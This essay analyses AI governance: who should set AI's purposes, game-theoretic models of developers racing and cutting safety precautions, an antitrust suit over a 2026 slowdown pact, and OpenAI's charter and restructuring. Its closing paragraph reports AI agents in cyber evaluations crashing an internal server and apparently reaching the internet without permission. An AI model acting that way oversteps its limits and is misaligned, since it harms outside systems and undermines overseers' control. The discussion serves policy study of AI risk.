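Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar ideas to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control of these technologies. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people, which took about 40 years. In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan adds that it wasn't the electric company's job to work out how factories should change. He thinks the same is true of AI companies.

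If so, millions of decisions by hospitals, schools, firms and individuals will determine what AI is for. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of why a developer can't make these decisions for them. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The best defences are therefore outside the model, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor list five places where control can sit: governments, model developers, application developers, organisations that deploy AI, and users. They would usually put it as far down that list as possible.

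They also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as beliefs about superintelligence. They prefer policies that people with very different values can accept and that would do some good, or at least no harm, even if the forecasts behind them were wrong. Reporting rules and whistleblower protections meet this standard, but licences to build AI don't.

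A sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cites past restrictions that governments regretted. American officials once treated encryption software as something like a weapon, limited its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, uses that few of the officials had in mind.

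### Choosing a direction without choosing an end

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes a position between Hayek's and that of the statement's signatories. He wants people to be selective and speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack and don't depend on a central authority. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

He illustrates it with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and public data give early warning. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from open instructions. Most people do nothing except rely on good air filters. About 60% follow simple advice on masks and staying at home, and the disease dies out within two months. The response doesn't require people to agree on what makes a good life or to obey orders.

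Buterin defends each part of the idea by asking what happens without it. If people spread technology widely but ignore defence, everyone stays at risk until somebody offers protection and takes over permanently. If they pursue safety through central control, the central authority can itself become dangerous. His example is the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If they try to slow technology down, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

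For AI, Buterin favours tools that extend a person's mind over systems that act by themselves, and he would encourage them mainly through the courts, by making users liable for the damage their AI does. Users would then want systems that do only what they ask. He would consider making developers liable too, as well as the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks on the way to a disaster, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. He has a direction in mind and would give everyone incentives to follow it, but he chooses between technologies by whether they leave people free to pursue their own ends, not by which ends he prefers.

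### Who the public is, and how it could know

Pluralists, meaning those who would leave ends to users, can start by asking whose support is needed to lift the ban. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify this. The institute released a poll of Americans with it, but a superintelligence built in California would affect people in India just as much. If Americans agreed to lift the ban and Indians refused, would it stay? The result would also depend on what counts as "strong" support and who words the question.

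Supporters can fairly reply that a one-sentence petition can't be expected to contain voting rules, and that countries hold referendums and ratify treaties without first settling the philosophical questions about consent. This is a good reply for laws within one country, but a weaker one for the world as a whole, because no institution can hold a global vote.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts disagree about AI risk because they have different worldviews, and that evidence is unlikely to settle the matter. If they are right, a ban that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus would be permanent in practice. Some signatories might be happy with that, but the statement they signed allows for the ban to be lifted.

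The public also can't easily know what it is choosing. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. If a citizens' assembly had met in 1885 to decide what electricity was for, it would probably have talked about lamps. It could hardly have planned the electric factory, which factory owners took another generation to work out.

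Advocates of a common direction have two answers to this. First, they propose deciding in stages rather than once in advance. SPICE's funder stopped the project at one stage and asked what the researchers had learnt about the next, rather than asking the public to rule on cooling the planet. Second, they argue that governments can favour a direction without forecasting every use. Germany, China and others subsidised solar power before it could compete, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. The governments had to know that they wanted cheap electricity without carbon emissions, but not who would install the panels or where.

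Solar power had a clear aim, however, and engineers could measure progress towards it. "AI that helps workers" is much vaguer, because software that helps a senior lawyer may replace a junior one. The case for specialised tools is also harder to make now that general models solve problems, including famous ones in mathematics, that people once expected to need special systems. A society that allowed only specialised AI would give up more than it would have seemed to in 2020. That might still be the right choice, but Harari's phrase "completely unnecessary" understates the loss.

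### What users' choices leave out

Users' choices also affect people who never agreed to them. Pluralists acknowledge this. Hayek wanted laws against theft and fraud, and Buterin wants users to pay for the damage they do. Both remedies work best when victims can show who harmed them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that victims could never show this with social media, where researchers still argue about what the platforms did to people, and market forces failed to align the companies' profits with the public good.

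Hayek also tells governments to disregard one kind of harm. When a new competitor takes a shopkeeper's customers, he says, her loss mustn't count against the benefits to everyone else, because she has gained all her life from thousands of similar changes that hurt other people. This argument is persuasive when a candlemaker loses his trade to the light bulb and finds other work in a richer town, but less so when a machine can do nearly all the work a person can. It relies on such changes improving everybody's chances in the long run, and the candlemaker might have nothing left to sell. Hayek accepted elsewhere in the book that governments could guarantee a minimum income, which would keep the candlemaker from poverty but wouldn't give him back a part in the economy.

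AI also differs from electricity, which is the same in a church as in a casino, because developers train their models to favour some answers over others. When a child asks for help with an essay, the model can write it or ask her what she thinks. The developer sets the default, and she can change it if she knows how, but people often leave defaults alone. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that participation in an American company's pension plan rose from about half to 86% after the company began to enrol new staff unless they opted out. A developer that chooses how a model teaches by default is therefore making a decision about education, even if it doesn't intend to.

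How a developer makes money also favors some purposes over others, though its customers may all think they are buying the same neutral tool. A developer that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot. One that charges for each employee who uses its model loses money if the customer lays off those employees, while one that charges for each finished task doesn't.

Pluralists can answer that this is a case for competition. If one company's tutor does too much of the child's homework, her parents can find another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openly released models partly for this reason, and OpenAI also says it wants to spread AI widely. But a company that supplied most of the world's general AI would be making decisions for a large part of the economy according to one plan. That is close to what Hayek feared from governments, and his argument about concentrated power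 also applies to companies.

Even the spread of electricity depended on public decisions as well as users' choices. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms had no electricity, because private companies didn't expect to profit from running lines to them. The federal government decided that farms should have it and lent money to farmers' cooperatives, but left farmers to choose how to use the power. Within about 20 years nearly every farm was connected.

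### Decisions that nobody can undo

Pluralism depends on trial and error, so it is weakest where people can't recover from an error. Suppose ten groups each explore a different use of AI, and each has a 5% chance of finding something very valuable that everyone else can then copy. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% if a single authority makes one attempt. Now suppose ten developers each have to judge whether a superintelligence is safe to build, that it isn't, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is also about 40%. These calculations assume that the groups succeed or fail independently, which real developers don't, since they read the same research and hire the same people. But they show why letting many people decide separately can be good for discovery, where one success is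 enough for everybody, and bad for safety, where one mistake can ruin everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the safety problem the unilateralist's curse.

The pluralists leave room for this in different ways. Hayek distrusts the instinct for common purpose in whole nations, but says it still serves a small group well in a sudden emergency. *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the comparison with past technologies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. In the same talk, Narayanan doubted that AI systems were close to making the great creative leaps of human science, but AI's later results in mathematics have weakened that doubt. His confidence that there will be no discontinuity depends partly on that doubt, though his point about factories doesn't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026),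 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become the goal.

Buterin goes furthest, because he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if liability proved too weak. Chips for large data centres, but not for home computers, would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all of these chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. Buterin dislikes central control, but this would be a collective decision about pace, and the three bodies wouldn't have to agree on what AI is for.

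Pluralists can still raise the serious objection that people may not be able to undo the controls either. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that as models become cheaper to build, a government trying to keep dangerous AI from spreading will need ever stronger powers, until it is deciding what researchers may publish. They think it could end up with permanent authority over every powerful new digital technology. A temporary ban therefore needs an ending that somebody can enforce. The Statement on Superintelligence gives conditions for ending the ban but doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met.

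### Which decisions suit which view

Leaving the choice to users works best when they bear most of the consequences, can see the results and can change their minds. A hospital that wants to try using AI to book appointments knows more about its patients than a national assembly does, and it can go back to telephone booking if the system fails. Most decisions about how to use AI are like this. Setting a common purpose for all of them would waste what hospitals, schools and firms know about their own work.

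Deciding together works better when one party's choice binds everyone, and best when the decision can be a veto. Whether to build a superintelligence is the clearest case. The public can refuse the risk without knowing what such a machine would be used for, so Collingridge's dilemma is less of a problem for a veto than for a detailed plan. Public spending also needs a collective choice, because a ministry that pays for research has to favour some ends over others. Access needs one too, as the American farms showed. In both cases a government can choose what to support or whom to reach and leave people free to use the results as they like.

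Neither view deals well with changes that are small and reversible one at a time but hard to undo once they add up. A manager lets an AI draft her reports, then choose which problems to report, then settle most of them. She could take back any of these tasks the next morning. But if every firm does the same for ten years, few people may still know how to do the work, and no single decision would have been important enough to put to a vote. Stage-by-stage reviews like the one that stopped the SPICE balloon might catch some of this, but they depend on a project having a funder and a next stage, which a habit spreading through a whole economy doesn't have.

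## The view that competition is the obstacle, whatever the purposes

Whether a society chooses a direction for AI or leaves the choice to users, developers may not feel free to follow it. Some people think this is because of competition. They argue that even a developer that sincerely wants to benefit humanity will skip precautions if it expects a rival to win by skipping them, and that two developers with the same good aim can push each other into doing so. On this view, fear of rivals is not only one of the reasons developers give for building AGI but also determines how carefully they build it.

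Some developers describe competition as the obstacle to slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), any lab that slowed down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage.

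A company that promises to stop once everyone else stops doesn't have to do anything until the others do, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. But they describe a problem that researchers have modelled for more than a decade.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety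 0.2, which scores 0.4 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety (*s* = 1) if µ/(*en*) is more than 1. The table shows the risk of disaster from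 the paper's formulas when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, so the model doesn't show that purposes are irrelevant. Teams that care little about who wins will be careful. But the more teams there are, the closer their aims need to be. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, two teams take full care if enmity is 0.5 or less, while five teams do so only if it is 0.2 or less.

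Adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (a high µ). Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

More surprisingly, a close race becomes very dangerous in this model when the teams know each other's positions. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.1. The runner-up can overtake it by giving up slightly more than 0.1 of safety relative to the leader. The leader can deter this only by being so unsafe already that the runner-up would rather lose than go lower. At full enmity, that means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster.

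Among other simplifications, the model assumes that each team chooses once, without responding to what the others do, and that everyone agrees about how dangerous a given shortcut is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. Later models let the race unfold over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose in each of many rounds whether to follow precautions, which cost money and slow them down.

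### A worked illustration

A simpler example, with illustrative numbers, shows why good and similar aims may not be enough. Ash and Birch are now equally able developers who agree on how long the world should wait for AI and who should get it first. Each values winning at 1, a win by the other at 1 − *d*, and a disaster at 0.

If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. Each then has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − *d*), which is 1 − *d*/2. If Ash alone cuts precautions, it is certain to win but runs a risk *r* of disaster, so its expected payoff is 1 − *r*. Mutual care is therefore stable only if 1 − *d*/2 is at least 1 − *r*, or *d* ≤ 2*r*.

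If both cut, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is still *r*, so each can expect (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*/2). If Birch cuts and Ash stays careful, Birch is certain to win and Ash can expect only (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*). With a 10% risk of disaster, Ash's prospects are as follows.

| What they do | Ash's payoff if *d* = 0.1 | Ash's payoff if *d* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 0.95 | 0.75 |
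| Only Ash cuts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both cut | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Only Birch cuts | 0.81 | 0.45 |

When *d* is 0.5, Ash and Birch each do better by cutting, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut and end up with 0.675, when they could have had 0.75 if neither had cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing that Birch is careful only makes it safer for Ash to cut.

When *d* is 0.1, Ash does better by being careful as long as Birch is careful too. But if Birch cuts, Ash expects 0.855 from cutting and 0.81 from staying careful. Cutting is Ash's better response to cutting for any *d* above 0, because (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*/2) is then larger than (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*). So two developers with nearly identical aims can end up racing because each suspects the other has already started.

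The more similar their aims are, the less assurance they need. With *d* at 0.1, Ash should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that Birch will be careful too. With *d* at 0.02, a 9% chance is enough, while at 0.15 Ash needs a 73% chance. A shared purpose can therefore make up for some lack of trust.

The danger a developer perceives matters too. If Ash thinks cutting carries only a 2% risk, care can hold only if *d* is 0.04 or less. A well-intentioned developer who thinks the risk is low may therefore be harder to restrain than a greedy one who thinks it is high.

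### What a shared vision leaves in place

*d* can reflect a private prize as well as a difference in purpose. Ash wants AI to empower individuals and Birch wants it to serve a government, so each would be disappointed with the other's success. But suppose both want to cure Alzheimer's disease and give the cure to everybody. Patients gain just as much whichever company finds it, but only the winner gets the profits, the fame and its pick of the best researchers. If differences of purpose account for 0.25 of *d* and the prize for another 0.25, complete agreement about the purpose only reduces *d* from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above the limit of 0.2.

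Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the contest for such a prize from a second problem, that each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, with three labs racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab may put into capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

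Removing the contest first, so that no lab gains by arriving before the others, closes over 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. This figure probably overstates the contest's importance. If Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two problems, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. He also took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. The model illustrates how a prize could lead labs to race even when they all fear the same catastrophe, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the present race is due to the prize.

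### Evidence from players, and replies from theory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs. In each round, they chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A participant who won or tied could then suffer a setback. Each unsafe choice raised the probability of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

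The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. In a further, exploratory analysis of the data from 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

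This fits the idea that people cut precautions because rivals do, rather than because they like danger, but it is limited evidence about AI companies. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests failed, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. In a real catastrophe, careful developers would suffer too, which gives rivals more reason to restrain each other.

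Some theorists accept that developers are rivals but deny that racing is in their interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of the prisoner's-dilemma picture overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the illustration, this would mean that *d* is smaller and *r* larger than the racers think. If so, better evidence about the danger could achieve some of what people expect from treaties.

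Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that even firms that care only about profit might slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety improves at a fixed rate, and two firms risk a disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, but continual racing is not a stable outcome if the danger is high, because each firm has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Competition is therefore not always the obstacle, though it would be unwise to rely on everyone becoming frightened enough of AI to be careful.

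Removing competition does not eliminate the risk either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a monopolist would also keep advancing until the extra profit no longer justified the extra danger to its business, because it has no reason to count everyone else's losses.

Competition might make AI safer if customers want safe products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety. This seems most likely to work for harms that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that makes a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Amodei now thinks that investing in safety is not enough and that developers must also slow down.

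### Verification, liability and shared gains

When *d* is 0.1, Ash and Birch mostly need verification. If an inspector can show each that the other is careful, care is the best choice for both. When *d* is 0.5, an inspector's report is not enough, since Ash would cut even if it knew Birch was being careful. Fast detection could still help, because if Birch can see Ash cutting and match it before Ash wins, Ash can't get the 0.90 for cutting alone. Ash would then get 0.75 if both stay careful and 0.675 if both cut, so it should stay careful.

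*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, they may still stop, but they may also race forever because neither expects the other to notice its restraint in time. A shorter delay brings the stopping point closer to where it would be if each could observe the other perfectly. But monitoring doesn't fully replace trust. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every outcome of the model is disastrous. With a middling amount of trust, somewhat better monitoring can even do harm, because a firm that had planned to stop on an agreed date may instead keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped.

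This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' capabilities increases danger, because that finding comes from a race in which each team chooses only once. When firms can respond to each other, hiding capabilities becomes more dangerous, because a firm can build up a lead in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a longer lag between building a capability and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain. Inspectors would therefore need to see the models that developers use internally as well as those they sell.

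They would also need a rule worth verifying. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties or limit on speed. He expects the accord not to slow the race, since each lab still gains as much by going faster. In his model, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller reduction than a common limit on research would achieve. One lab slowing down alone would also achieve much less than the common limit, because its rivals would only partly follow.

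Liability makes cutting less attractive. With *d* at 0.5, a penalty for cutting of just over 0.225, on the same scale as the payoffs, would make care the better choice whatever the other company did. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to be twice as large. A penalty due only after a catastrophe would add very little, because the company would already have lost everything and might have nobody left to pay. Liability therefore has to apply to smaller accidents or to the shortcuts themselves, and liability for shortcuts again depends on verification.

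Sharing the gains reduces *d*. If the winner had to give the loser a sixth of its winnings, Ash would no longer gain by cutting while Birch was careful. If it had to give a quarter, both would get 0.75 whoever won, and neither would have any reason to cut. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a commitment to share enormous profits. Such a commitment reduces only the financial part of *d*, because a company can't share its prestige in this way and a government that fears a rival's values won't accept money instead.

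Developers could also share the technology. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. He acknowledges that in practice publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign competitors.

### The antitrust suit

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from doing some of these things, and in September 2026 the conflict reached an American court.

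On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least" enabled talks between the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He added that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Altman promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days after Amodei's call, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

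Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they accuse the four companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, in breach of the law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and an order to stop. They rely on public statements, with no leaked emails, and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

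According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut" around individual accountability. They accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask Congress or the White House for regulation. But if the racing models are right, individual accountability fails, because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. American courts have been unsympathetic to a similar argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

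The plaintiffs also have a point that the models tend to obscure. Ash and Birch's payoffs don't include the effects on their customers, and Gan says his common rule is best for the labs, not for society. A pace that suits the companies could be too slow for a patient waiting for a cure, or still too fast for people who bear the danger without sharing the profits.

Commentators disagree about who should fix this. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. It quotes a leading developer saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Karpf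 (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing it.

Clearer legal protection could probably cover talks about testing methods and security flaws. Extending it to an agreement on speed would be harder, because the plaintiffs say such an agreement is illegal. Yet a common limit on speed lowers the risk most in Gan's model. Developers who want one would be on safer legal ground asking Congress to impose it, though they would have to accept a pace that somebody else chose.

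## Whether a stated purpose binds the organisation that states it

A developer could also end a race by dropping out. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

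This promise could make a race safer if rivals believed it, because a leader that expects its closest competitor to join it has less reason to cut precautions. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. Anthropic or Google might already have met the trigger under a strict definition of AGI, but under the looser one that Greg Brockman seemed to use at the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reached AGI first and the promise no longer applies. A rule requiring developers to report an accident within 15 days is much less open to dispute.

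### The Charter and the 2026 principles

The five principles that Sam Altman published on 26 April 2026 do not include the Charter's promise to stop and assist. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods of joint safety work with governments and "other AGI efforts", but that describes a joint pause, after which OpenAI would still be competing. The principles also omit the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", although both documents oppose concentrated power.

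The new principles have not formally replaced the Charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, found the Charter still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the promise intact, but found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards that promise. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed the company's three main goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. The first and third are things for OpenAI to build, whereas under the Charter somebody else could fulfil the mission with OpenAI's help.

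OpenAI has two sets of principles. It talks more about the newer set, but the older set has more legal weight because two state attorneys general wrote it into the terms on which they let OpenAI restructure in 2025.

### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

OpenAI's nonprofit is a tax-exempt charity, so it has to describe its mission on a return every year. Willison (2026) collected the descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. He notes that they have some legal weight, since the tax authority can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption.

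| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | Aimed to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread its benefits widely and evenly, and share its own plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the part about sharing plans openly and working as part of a larger community |
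| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and planned to develop safe AI itself instead of helping the world to do so |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The last edit, in the 2024 return, attracted the most attention because it removed "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that every earlier filing contained the word, but OpenAI had added it only two years before. Earlier versions had instead mentioned "safe AI technology", so the 2024 return was still the first without any reference to safety. The edit also removed the pledge to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, the only part about who should receive them.

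Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which is benefiting humanity. This explanation has some merit, because the 2024 sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI was partly bringing its tax return into line with a document it had already published. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, replies that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

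OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return on the form until the 2023 filing. By then it had run a profit-making arm for four years and taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. The phrase was arguably still true of the nonprofit itself, but it did not stop the wider organisation from needing a return.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Until 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the profit-making arm, and investors could earn only up to a cap. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. California's attorney general objected in a letter, reported by The Markup (2025), that OpenAI's founding articles had "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to a charitable purpose. After pressure from him and his counterpart in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the company changed its plan. In October 2025 the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation,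 with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of it and a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the directors.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding document. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit, without specifying how much weight each should get. It also protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, unless nobody of sound judgement would approve of it. A board can therefore put its mission ahead of profit with little legal risk from stockholders, but it can usually defend putting profit first as well.

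Only stockholders can sue to enforce this balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares between them. In a company worth $800 billion, that is $16 billion of shares, so almost no member of the public could sue OpenAI. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Listing OpenAI would therefore let many more people sue, though few of them would want lower profits. According to a summary attached to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no Delaware public benefit corporation has been held liable for failing to serve its public mission.

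The attorneys general of California and Delaware got stricter terms for OpenAI than the law requires. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors may consider only the mission, and no one's financial interest, when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company has to publish the Charter and report every year on its progress towards the mission, and the nonprofit has to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to change that mission. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of any nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

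California represents humanity in holding OpenAI to its stated purpose, but the state also has interests of its own. The first commitment in the California agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. State officials who want OpenAI to stay may hesitate to punish it.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments and rated five as met and three as potentially broken. It could only presume the status of most of the others because too little information was public. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and that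 nobody had resisted. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, two of the eleven sit only on the nonprofit's board, following the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September.

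The Hugging Face hack in the summer of 2026 was the hardest test of the rule that directors may consider only the mission. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it was not required. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain argues that this may have broken the agreement. That is hard to establish, because staff who cared only about the mission could have made the same mistake, and it isn't known whether the safety committee had heard of the earlier problems. Outsiders can see what a company did much more easily than what its directors considered. A requirement to halt any evaluation in which agents reach the internet without permission would be narrower, but a court could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

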